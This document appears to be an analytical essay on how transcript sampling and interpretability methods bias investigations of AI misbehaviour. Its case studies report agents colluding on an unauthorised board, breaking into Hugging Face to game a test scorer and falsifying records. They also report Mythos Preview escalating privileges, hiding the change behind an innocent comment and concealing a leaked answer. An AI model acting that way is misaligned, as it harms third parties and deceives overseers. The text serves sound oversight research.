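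Williams and colleagues did not test whether removing identifying details changed the model's behaviour. Their replay of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations would include any such effect, but could not separate it from the effects of the different pipeline. Staff with access to the original text could measure it by running the original and redacted versions of each conversation through the same pipeline, several times each, and comparing the failure rates. If the rates matched, they would still need to compare attribution scores, because different mechanisms can produce the same failure.

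Public conversations avoid the privacy problem, but they are still redacted, because their publishers remove identifying details. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat through OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in production, so researchers could study that failure using text anyone may read. Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private traffic in tests by Williams and colleagues, off by a factor of 2.44 on average compared with 1.75.

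The match was much worse for failures connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six kinds of failure in this group, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished the work, and found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages. A false claim to have saved a file belongs in the same group of failures, and the stale-file version also needs a long conversation.

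## Transcripts chosen by keyword search: the METR and Redwood investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them began communicating through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, since many of them had been given impossible exercises.

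OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The agents were taking a test rather than serving customers, but like anyone with a production log, the researchers could not read every run, and OpenAI had chosen which ones they would see.

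### Two searches

On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. On the second visit, in early August, OpenAI explained that staff had picked the transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain, the vulnerabilities the agents used, or the address of the message board.

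To test this set, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers traced only three of those to agents in the set. A more thorough search by OpenAI raised the three to six. Six out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 16% to 68%, so OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them to agents in the set. Allowing for authors that the tracing missed, the share was roughly 30%, so the set that OpenAI had assembled by looking for signs of the attack lacked the agents that wrote most of the messages about it.

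For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI searched for a single term, the board's address followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts from 7 to 13 July. Of these, 1,074 came from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. This set and the earlier one together contained about 1,300 different transcripts, so roughly 180 were in both.

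The board's address had also been among the intrusion indicators. If matching one indicator had been enough to select a run, the first search would have returned nearly everything the second did. OpenAI must have applied some further condition or searched only part of the logs, and the published description doesn't specify which. With a single search term, anyone can tell which runs are selected.

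An investigator with only the 285 transcripts could learn how agents carried out and justified the attack, but not how often agents on the board joined in, because those transcripts were selected for signs of participation. The larger set provides that figure, about 700 out of 1,200, and allows comparisons between agents that used the board. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for about 10% of the transcripts that matched the search term, but only about 5% of the attackers. Based on those rounded figures, about 35 of the 122 Sol agents took part (29%), compared with about 665 of the 1,074 agents that ran on the research model (62%). The two groups may have differed in when they started and how long they could run, so the difference is worth investigating but doesn't establish that the models behave differently.

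The extra transcripts also changed how the researchers read the messages they already had. They had thought a word that kept appearing on the board referred to a phase of a joint project, but it was an agent's name. Until they could match messages to their writers, they weren't sure that each name belonged to a single agent. After the second visit they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With the third set of transcripts they could follow individual projects from message to message, and they found that the attack had grown out of a wider effort to trick the scorer.

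### The agents that stayed away

Neither search could return an agent that never touched the board and never attacked Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents probably did neither, and they are the comparison group for explaining why the others did.

Wijk and colleagues say that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible exercises. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, that 7,000 had impossible exercises, and that 900 of the 1,200 agents on the board were among those 7,000. Then 13% of the agents with impossible exercises reached the board, compared with 2% of the rest. An investigator could calculate these percentages from a list of runs and their exercises without opening a transcript.

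The list would not explain why the other 6,100 agents with impossible exercises did not join the board. They may never have noticed that other agents were within reach, in which case joining was mostly chance. Or many may have noticed and left the board alone, in which case the investigator should look for what made the difference. She would need their transcripts to tell which was true. OpenAI had given some exercises to more than one agent, so she could compare two agents with the same impossible exercise, only one of which joined the board.

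### Tracing messages to their authors

On the third visit, the researchers repeated their check on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts. They again drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that posted each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages. Another six came from agents in the set, but the action was missing, usually because the transcript broke off early or had lost some activity when the agent's computing environment reset. The search found no author for the remaining message.

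Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. This is consistent with a separate estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of these agents' activity. But the sample had only 100 messages, one of them untraced, so the true share of untraceable messages could be as high as about 5%, and the true figure behind the 93% could be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

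The check also measures the share of messages covered, which could be higher than the share of agents covered. If 200 agents missing from the set had each posted once, they would have written about 0.3% of the messages, and a random sample of 100 messages would include none of theirs about three times in four. Agents that communicated only elsewhere would not show up. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the same software. The researchers found the estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully.

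Even so, most investigators can't test a keyword search nearly this well. The board was a second record of the same events, so the researchers could see whom the search had missed. Chat logs rarely come with such a record, but some failures leave one. In the invented case of the assistant that falsely claims to have saved a file, the storage system would record what was saved and when, and an investigator could sample conversations from the mismatches without relying on what either party wrote.

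### Small scans and the motives of 100 agents

During the early visits, the researchers often had an AI classifier scan only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn at random from the 285. These scans gave strong evidence that agents often recognised they were acting outside their task. The researchers saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. By the rule of three, if a scan of 30 transcripts finds no such case, up to about 10% of the full set could still contain one.

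The investigators later scanned all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour. One scan looked for agents that tried to alert a human to what was going on, or considered doing so. It found between three and six, all of which briefly considered it and did nothing. If there were six, a random sample of 30 transcripts would have missed all of them about 87% of the time.

To find out why agents joined the attack, the researchers had AI agents label the motives of the 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. An agent could have several motives.

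| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling agent had to pick one main motive for each agent. It picked understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

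The 100 agents received 367 labels, nearly four each, which suggests that the labelling was generous. The bigger weakness is that all 100 had joined the attack. Tricking the scorer was already the main project on the board, so agents that stayed out of the attack may have wanted information about it just as much. In that case, wanting this information explains why agents were on the board but not why they attacked. Checking the agents that stayed out would have taken little work, because 533 agents were active on the board as the attack spread and over 90% joined, leaving at most about 50 to read. The report quotes one agent that stayed away because it judged the activity malicious.

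Sampling from the peak hour also over-represents agents that joined after the attack was under way. By then, other agents had found a way into Hugging Face's data and posted it on the board, so new agents could see that the attack worked when they decided whether to take part. The agents that first went looking for credentials had no such evidence. A sample spread over the whole attack, with extra weight on the earliest hours, would have been more likely to show what started it.

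### Excerpts chosen by AI agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. The researchers had six days to study over a thousand transcripts, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis.

In each scan, the model went through the transcripts piece by piece, listed the entries that best showed the behaviour in question, and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked further into some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions with the most noteworthy examples. The researchers then read the write-ups, which ran to well over a thousand pages, checked some excerpts by hand, and read some randomly chosen passages. They had little time to use the results of three of the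 twelve scans.

Most of what the researchers read had therefore been filtered by a model with known faults. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI reviewer's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When they asked another AI reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The researchers worry that the excerpts they received made the agents look better intentioned, or better coordinated, than they were.

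The AI reviewers also left things out. One omitted a large amount of data from an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. A scan for deception overlooked transcripts in which agents had falsified small parts of the record, and a later scan for this kind of falsification found at least 96. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a reviewer and one of the models under investigation. The researchers saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

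Like the filter in Anthropic's disempowerment study, the scans could miss relevant entries without anyone noticing. Scanning a random hundred transcripts with another developer's model would have given some idea of how much the results depended on which model did the scanning. Readers of the published report see an even narrower selection. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning verbatim, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 of them to be quoted in the public version. The rest are paraphrased or omitted.

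### The terms of access

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control for the investigation to count as independent. The company chose the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information. The agreed list of seven questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Some critics added that researchers who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient with the company.

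Wijk and colleagues largely concede the last point. They write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment, though they accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it, and they credit the company with inviting them back twice to examine more data.

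The tracing check supports the researchers on whether the transcripts were complete. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of many active agents, the copy of the board would have contained messages with no matching transcript, unless someone had removed those too. The critics have the better case on causes. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, before the period in scope began. Researchers can therefore see agents taking up a habit in the July transcripts that their model already had, but not how the model acquired it.

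### Advice on sampling and record-keeping

Much of the published advice on reading transcripts would have applied here. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling transcripts of different lengths, since patterns may differ between short and long runs, and reading only the start and end of some to cover more transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the runs ended, and they never established why a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking at tasks where repeated attempts gave very different results, which in this incident would mean pairs of agents that had the same exercise but behaved differently.

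For automated scanners, they advise running several models and reading the cases where the models disagree. They also advise making the scanner cite the passage behind each verdict, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. They warn that models may favour their own outputs or those of similar models, which is a reason not to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol alone to review its own transcripts.

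An investigator can follow this advice only if the developer has kept the records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published a year before the attack, set out what developers should store and hand over on request. Their list includes:

- complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with timestamps and identifiers
- a log of changes for each model version
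- what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, and the tool's state before and after
- for serious incidents, access to the same model version in the same environment, so that investigators can rerun the events

OpenAI's records were incomplete in ways that affected the sample. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. The typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Any sample defined by the hour in which agents joined the attack depends on these estimates. Messages from before 6 July were missing because OpenAI, while dealing with an earlier security problem, had replaced the software that held them.

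The researchers also had no access to the research model. OpenAI says that after the incident it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". That was an understandable precaution with a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but it meant that nobody could rerun a transcript with one thing changed or examine the model's internal computation while it decided to join. The researchers could study only what the agents had written, and Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision.

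Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs further investigation. The extension should cover more than the runs that match a search for the incident. If OpenAI kept only the transcripts that mention the message board, it would eventually delete the transcripts of every agent that was given an impossible exercise and simply gave up. Keeping a few hundred of those transcripts, drawn at random from the same days, would take little storage and would give later investigators a comparison set.

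## Interpretability on hand-picked transcripts

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not examine the model itself. AI companies can look inside their own models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies of a model's internal computation while it misbehaves. Their researchers worked on small sets of transcripts, which they mostly chose because the failure was striking, they could reproduce it, or their tools gave a readable result.

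### The tools

A model's activations are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite one layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. OpenAI calls these entries latents, and Anthropic calls them features. Researchers name a feature after the passages that activate it most, so a feature named "security bypass" is strongly active on passages about getting around security.

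A feature's name describes only when it is active. To find out what the feature does, researchers use steering, in which they add the feature to the activations or subtract it while the model writes, and see whether the behaviour changes.

Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it gave only to selected partners. The verbalizer is a model that describes the content of the activations at one token in ordinary words (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). It can make up details, so Anthropic relies on a concept only if the verbalizer mentions it consistently, preferably at several tokens.

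An attribution graph covers more of the computation but explains only one output token at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's neurons with features that imitate them, then calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others on one prompt. The resulting diagram leads from the words of the prompt to the next token, with "error nodes" representing whatever the features failed to imitate. The researchers cut the diagram down to its most influential parts, then suppress some of those features in the original model to check that the output changes as predicted.

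### Two cover-ups

Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally broke a rule and then hid that they had. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none from the final version. The company examined two of these cases in detail, both from internal sessions.

In one session, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to put code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have. It wrote the code to disable itself afterwards, and added a comment with an innocent explanation, that this would keep later file comparisons clean. While the model ran the cleanup commands, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

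In the other transcript, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval to make the result look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

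Anthropic concludes that these early versions were aware of their deception, even where their writing left this ambiguous. The internal evidence matters most in the session with the configuration file, because the comment there could have been sincere. In the database session, the model's written reasoning had already revealed the deception, but the internal evidence still provides a useful comparison. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the careless search. They became active only after the answer appeared, so the subject of the session alone can't explain them.

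Neither analysis reports how often the same features are active when a model writes self-deleting code for an honest reason. Features for bad behaviour also appear in innocent text. When Anthropic searched training transcripts for them, it had to discard groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Anthropic did run a control when it looked for signs that the model privately treats a conversation as a test. It found these signs in 7.6% of the turns in its simulated audits, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary Claude Code sessions. Counting how often concealment features are active in a few hundred ordinary cleanup scripts would show how much weight those features deserve.

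Another session shows that a feature's name can be a misleading guide to its effect on behaviour. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the credentials for signing were missing. The model eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during much of this. When Anthropic weakened the feature, the model stopped searching for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic strengthened it moderately, the searching also declined, because the model more often refused to continue.

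In some other settings, moderately strengthening the feature made the misbehaviour more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic thinks the feature both makes the risky idea more prominent and carries a negative association that can trigger refusal. A researcher who tested only the credential session would have good causal evidence about that session but could still predict the wrong effect in other settings.

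### One prompt with several endings

A single transcript contains the failure along with everything else that was happening. The credential session involved a software bug, low-level system tools and a user who insisted that the model had done this before, and features for all of these may have been active. Rerunning the model from the same point gives the researcher failing and harmless continuations that share this background.

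Anthropic applied interpretability to transcripts of destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked the model to delete. It took real internal transcripts, cut each one just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times. When the model reasoned before acting, it was less likely to take a destructive action. The researchers then steered the model with a panel of features and similar directions that they expected to matter. Strengthening directions for calm, positive emotions reduced this reasoning and increased destructive actions, while strengthening directions for frustration, paranoia and caution had the opposite effect. In otherwise similar unsteered transcripts, the positive directions were also more active just before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think. The two results support each other, but the panel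 can't reveal causes that the researchers didn't think to include.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a similar contrast to search a dictionary of about two million latents. They studied two models at OpenAI, one that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health advice and one that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They picked prompts that led to both good and bad answers, and collected 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second.

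For each answer, they estimated how much every latent had contributed to it. The exact method would be to set a latent to its average value, and measure how much this raises the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. That would require a separate run for each latent, so they used an approximation:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here, a is the model's activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the log-loss changes with the activation. A latent scores high if it is unusually active and increasing it would make the answer more likely. They averaged δ over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the good answer's score from the bad answer's.

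The subtraction can change which latent comes out on top, as these invented numbers show:

| Latent | Activation above average | Gradient, bad answer | Gradient, good answer | Score, bad answer | Score, good answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health topics | 3 | −0.20 | −0.19 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Provocative tone | 1 | −0.30 | +0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

The health latent raises the good answer's probability almost as much as the bad answer's, so it can't explain why the model gave the bad one. A researcher with only the bad answer would still rank this latent first, because removing it would cut that answer's probability by about 45%. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations in the two scores are identical and the scores differ only because of the gradients.

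*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to satisfy the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Features representing those biases were active in every chat, including those in which the model behaved normally. Comparing activations in failing and ordinary chats would cancel such features out, but comparing attribution scores might not, because the same feature can push towards the bad answer and away from the good one.

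Dupre la Tour and Mossing used steering to test the 100 latents with the largest differences, and GPT-5 graded the new answers. More of these latents changed the behaviour than of the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. Surprisingly, the same latent, which they call the "provocative" feature, came first for both models. It is most active on angry political writing. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent tested.

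The steering results are good evidence that the latent can cause both failures. They are weaker evidence that it caused every failure in the sample, because the researchers averaged the scores over all pairs, and an average can obscure a different mechanism that caused a minority of the failures. The researchers also warn that the approximation is poor where the gradient changes sharply between the latent's actual and average values.

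### Prompts that fail only sometimes

A study of this kind needs prompts that produce both good and bad answers. This requirement can exclude a failure mechanism from the sample. Suppose a log contains 200 failures. Of these, 100 come from 1,000 risky prompts that each fail one time in ten, and 100 come from 100,000 ordinary prompts that each fail one time in a thousand. A researcher reruns each failing prompt 20 times and keeps those that produce at least one good answer and one bad one. She keeps about 88 of the risky prompts and two of the ordinary ones. If the ordinary prompts fail through a different mechanism, she has almost no examples of it.

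She can avoid this by using the bad answer in the log and rerunning the prompt only to get a good one, which nearly all of these prompts will produce. She still needs access to the same version of the model, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend scoring only answers the model itself produced.

Some prompts have the opposite problem and almost never produce a good answer. In one example that Lindsey and colleagues studied, a user asked for the top law schools, and the model listed them and then told the user to call 9-1-1 if they ever witnessed a crime. When the researchers ran the model 50 times from the end of the list, 42% of the continuations mentioned 9-1-1, but 56% urged the user to vote, another of the biases. The original transcript had therefore shown the less common of the two failures. Only one of the 50 continuations did neither, so the researchers would have had to start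 from an earlier point to get a proper set of good answers.

### The case for choosing by hand

Random sampling is impractical for the rarest failures. If one transcript in a million contained a cover-up, a researcher would need to search about ten million transcripts to collect ten cases, using a monitor that could recognise every one. Anthropic had only the cases that its monitoring and its employees had come across, and it made sense to examine them even though they weren't a random sample.

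One case is also enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs. One example shows that a language model can plan a rhyme ahead when writing a couplet, though many people would have guessed that it improvises until the last word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to follow a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit". Showing that a model can do this doesn't require a random sample of poems.

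Clear cases are also much easier to trace. An attribution graph works best when the failure depends on a single token. For example, when a user asked the same reward-pleasing model for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph within one or two hours, and that testing that picture can take longer. It is reasonable to spend that time on a clean example before moving on to messy ones.

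These arguments justify starting with hand-picked cases. They don't justify treating the mechanism found in those cases as the cause of the incident.

### What ten matching cases can prove

Suppose a researcher draws ten failures at random from a log, traces each one, and finds mechanism A every time. At 95% confidence, other mechanisms could still account for up to about 26% of failures, the same limit as for the ten test runs that produced no goblin. To bring the limit below 10%, she would need 29 cases, all showing A. Anthropic examined two cover-ups. Even if they had been drawn at random, two cases would leave room for other mechanisms in up to 78% of failures.

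Ten hand-picked cases put no limit on how common other mechanisms are, unless she knows how much the picking favoured A. Suppose that a failure caused by A is r times as likely to be noticed as a failure with another cause, and that her ten cases are otherwise random. Other mechanisms then cause at most 26% of the noticed failures, which makes them at most 0.35 times as common as A. In the whole log, they could be up to 0.35 × r times as common. They could account for 87% of failures if r is 20, and 97% if r is 100. Usually nobody knows r, so the ten cases are compatible with A causing only a small share of failures.

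Lindsey and colleagues traced three biased answers in the reward-pleasing model and found that one explanation did not fit them all. When a user asked for a one-line poem, the model usually added a second rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing the reward-bias features cut the probability of this addition from about 48% to 12%. In the law-school answer, suppressing the features reduced mentions of 9-1-1 from 42% to 6% and of voting from 56% to zero. But the chocolate answer came mostly through other pathways, which were active in recipe contexts and pushed directly towards "chocolate". The reward-bias features contributed only weakly, although suppressing them was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

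If the researchers had stopped after the poem and law school prompts, they would reasonably have described one mechanism for all the biases. The third prompt revealed another, the recipe pathway, but one answer out of three is almost no evidence of how often that pathway matters. The setting was also unusually easy, because Anthropic had trained the biases into the model and knew what they were.

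An organisation with a complete list of its known incidents can often trace a random sample in about the time it would take to trace the most dramatic ones, provided that its tools work on both. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos Preview. If there were 30, and ten drawn at random all showed mechanism A, then with 95% confidence at most six of the 30 had another cause. The limit of six wouldn't cover incidents that the monitoring had missed.

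### Prompts that the tool can explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published success cases, which they describe as "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". Each prompt published in such a study has therefore been selected twice, first because someone thought it worth trying and then because the method produced a readable result.

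The second selection favours some mechanisms over others. The original graphs show what information moves from one token to another but not why the model's attention (the part that looks back at earlier tokens) selected it. Anthropic has since extended the method to cover some of this. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they can miss a failure that occurs because a feature was inactive. In the invented log of false save claims, the stale file probably involves attention, and the missing tool call is an action the model didn't take. The ignored error might be the easiest to trace, and it is also the failure users reported most often.

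Ameisen and colleagues expect pairs of prompts to help find silent features, since a feature missing from one prompt may be active in the other. OpenAI's researchers had a related problem when they compared a model before and after training on bad advice. They first looked at the latents whose activity had increased most, and found several for misaligned personas, but this ranking could not find latents that had become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* then examined the latents whose activity had dropped most, and found several that represented helpful-assistant personas and helped to keep the model aligned.

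Unusual text is also hard to trace. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't see where the refusal came from. They suspect the prompt was too unlike the text they had used to train their replacement for the neurons. Even on ordinary text, their largest replacement for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts chosen to leave out the easiest predictions. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a later attempt to automate the reading of such graphs, reports medium confidence on short factual prompts and low confidence on long chains of reasoning or adversarial prompts, both of which serious incidents with agents tend to involve.

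A tool can also make one mechanism look like several. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Features in larger dictionaries tended to apply more narrowly. An investigator who looked for a feature common to every failing prompt might find none and wrongly conclude that the failures had different causes.

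Anthropic also used features to choose which transcripts to read. While training Mythos Preview, it regularly sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each feature on a list covering concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It flagged any transcript with an activation in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and staff read the most worrying ones. One of these, which a text search might have missed, came from an exercise that asked the model to delete files but, because of a bug, gave it no tool to do so. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active.

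Flagging transcripts by feature activation is a clever way to find new cases. But the flagged transcripts can't show how often misbehaviour comes with guilt or concealment features, because those features are the reason for the flag. The card states that the model "often recognizes transgressive actions as such", but the evidence for this is partly circular in any episode found through those features. The method would also miss misbehaviour that activates none of the listed features.

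Another recent tool may miss habitual misbehaviour for a similar reason. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a research digest, describes a method for reading what its developers call a model's "global workspace". They acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour may bypass this workspace entirely. The goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors, which training had repeatedly rewarded, could be a habit of this sort.

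Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant chance that their method would miss an important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem should lower anyone's estimate of the danger only slightly. Anthropic reports that it had difficulty using Mythos Preview's internal features to explain why some misbehaviour had increased during training. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the misbehaviour sometimes worked better.

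A researcher can limit selection bias by drawing failures at random and recording every one she tries to trace, including those where the tool fails. Suppose she traces 100 random failures, gets a readable result for 25, and finds mechanism A in all 25. If she reports only those 25, A appears to be the sole cause. If she also reports the other 75, readers can see that A could account for anywhere from 25% to 100% of the sample.

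She can learn something about the other 75 without tracing them by suppressing A's features in the model and rerunning all 100 prompts, along with a set of ordinary prompts to check that the model still works normally. If the failure disappears from the 25 but continues in most of the others, the cases where it continues have a cause that A's features don't control. If it disappears from all 100, A's features are at least necessary in each case, though another mechanism may be acting through them or alongside them.

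## An experiment on prompt sets that mix two mechanisms

Even a well-drawn incident prompt set may contain failures with several mechanisms. A researcher who looks for a circuit in it will usually find just one, because the standard methods average over all the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two unrelated tasks to see what circuit this averaging produces when the prompts don't share a mechanism.

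### From many prompts to one circuit

These methods treat a model as a network of components in which each connection carries one component's output into a later one. GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, has tens of thousands of connections, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has around a million.

Scoring a connection requires two versions of each prompt. In the entity binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with words such as "Box D contains the". The second version, the counterfactual, asks about a box that isn't on the list. The most direct test replaces what a connection carries on the real prompt with what it carries on the counterfactual, then measures how much the model's preference for the right answer drops. Testing every connection separately is slow, and Rai and colleagues could do this only for GPT-2. For most of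 their experiments they used EAP-IG, which estimates all the scores together from gradients.

The researcher then averages each connection's scores over the n prompts in the set:

S(e) = (1/n) × sum of s(e; xᵢ),

where s(e; xᵢ) is the attribution score of connection e on prompt i. She ranks the connections by S and keeps the top ones as the circuit. Some researchers keep a fixed share, and the main results here use 5%. Others keep adding connections until the circuit reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%.

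Averaging discards information about which prompts each connection mattered for. A connection that scores 0.1 on every prompt has the same average as one that scores 1.0 on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest.

### How the circuit gets its mark

Faithfulness has this formula:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every connection carries the counterfactual's activations. The function m is the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one before it converts them into probabilities. To compute m(C), the researcher uses the real prompt's activations on the circuit's connections and the counterfactual's on all the others.

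Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model scores the right object 4 points above a wrong one, which makes it about 55 times as likely. The right object is 1 point below the wrong one with the empty circuit and 3 points above it with the circuit being tested. The faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A circuit that left the right object 1.85 points below would score −0.17, which is worse than the empty circuit.

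The score can also go above 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Of the 817 faithfulness values that Rai and colleagues tabulate for their variant tests, 125 lie outside 0 to 1, and the highest is 2.49. That value came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a version of the box task with coloured boxes, which the full model got right only 57% of the time. When the full model barely outperforms the empty circuit, the denominator is small, so a modest change in m(C) changes the score a lot.

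### Two tasks, one circuit

In their main experiment, Rai and colleagues combined the box task with simple addition ("10 + 50 =") on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how circuits found on different prompts scored on each task. The two scores for single-task circuits on their own tasks come from the paper's separate tests of task variants.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
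|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.93 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither of the first two circuits works on the other's task, so the model evidently relies on different connections for addition and for boxes. But the circuit found on the half-and-half set does about as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. Its average faithfulness is 0.81, just above the usual target of 0.80. A researcher who didn't know that the set contained two tasks would have good reason to report one circuit and start looking for a single function.

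An earlier version of the paper gave the mixed circuit scores of 0.90 on addition and 0.85 on entity binding. The exact scores therefore shouldn't carry much weight, but both versions show the same pattern.

Averaging explains most of this result. Mixing two tasks in equal parts halves every score that comes from only one task, but the ranking within each task stays the same. The strongest connections for addition and the strongest for boxes are both in the top 5%.

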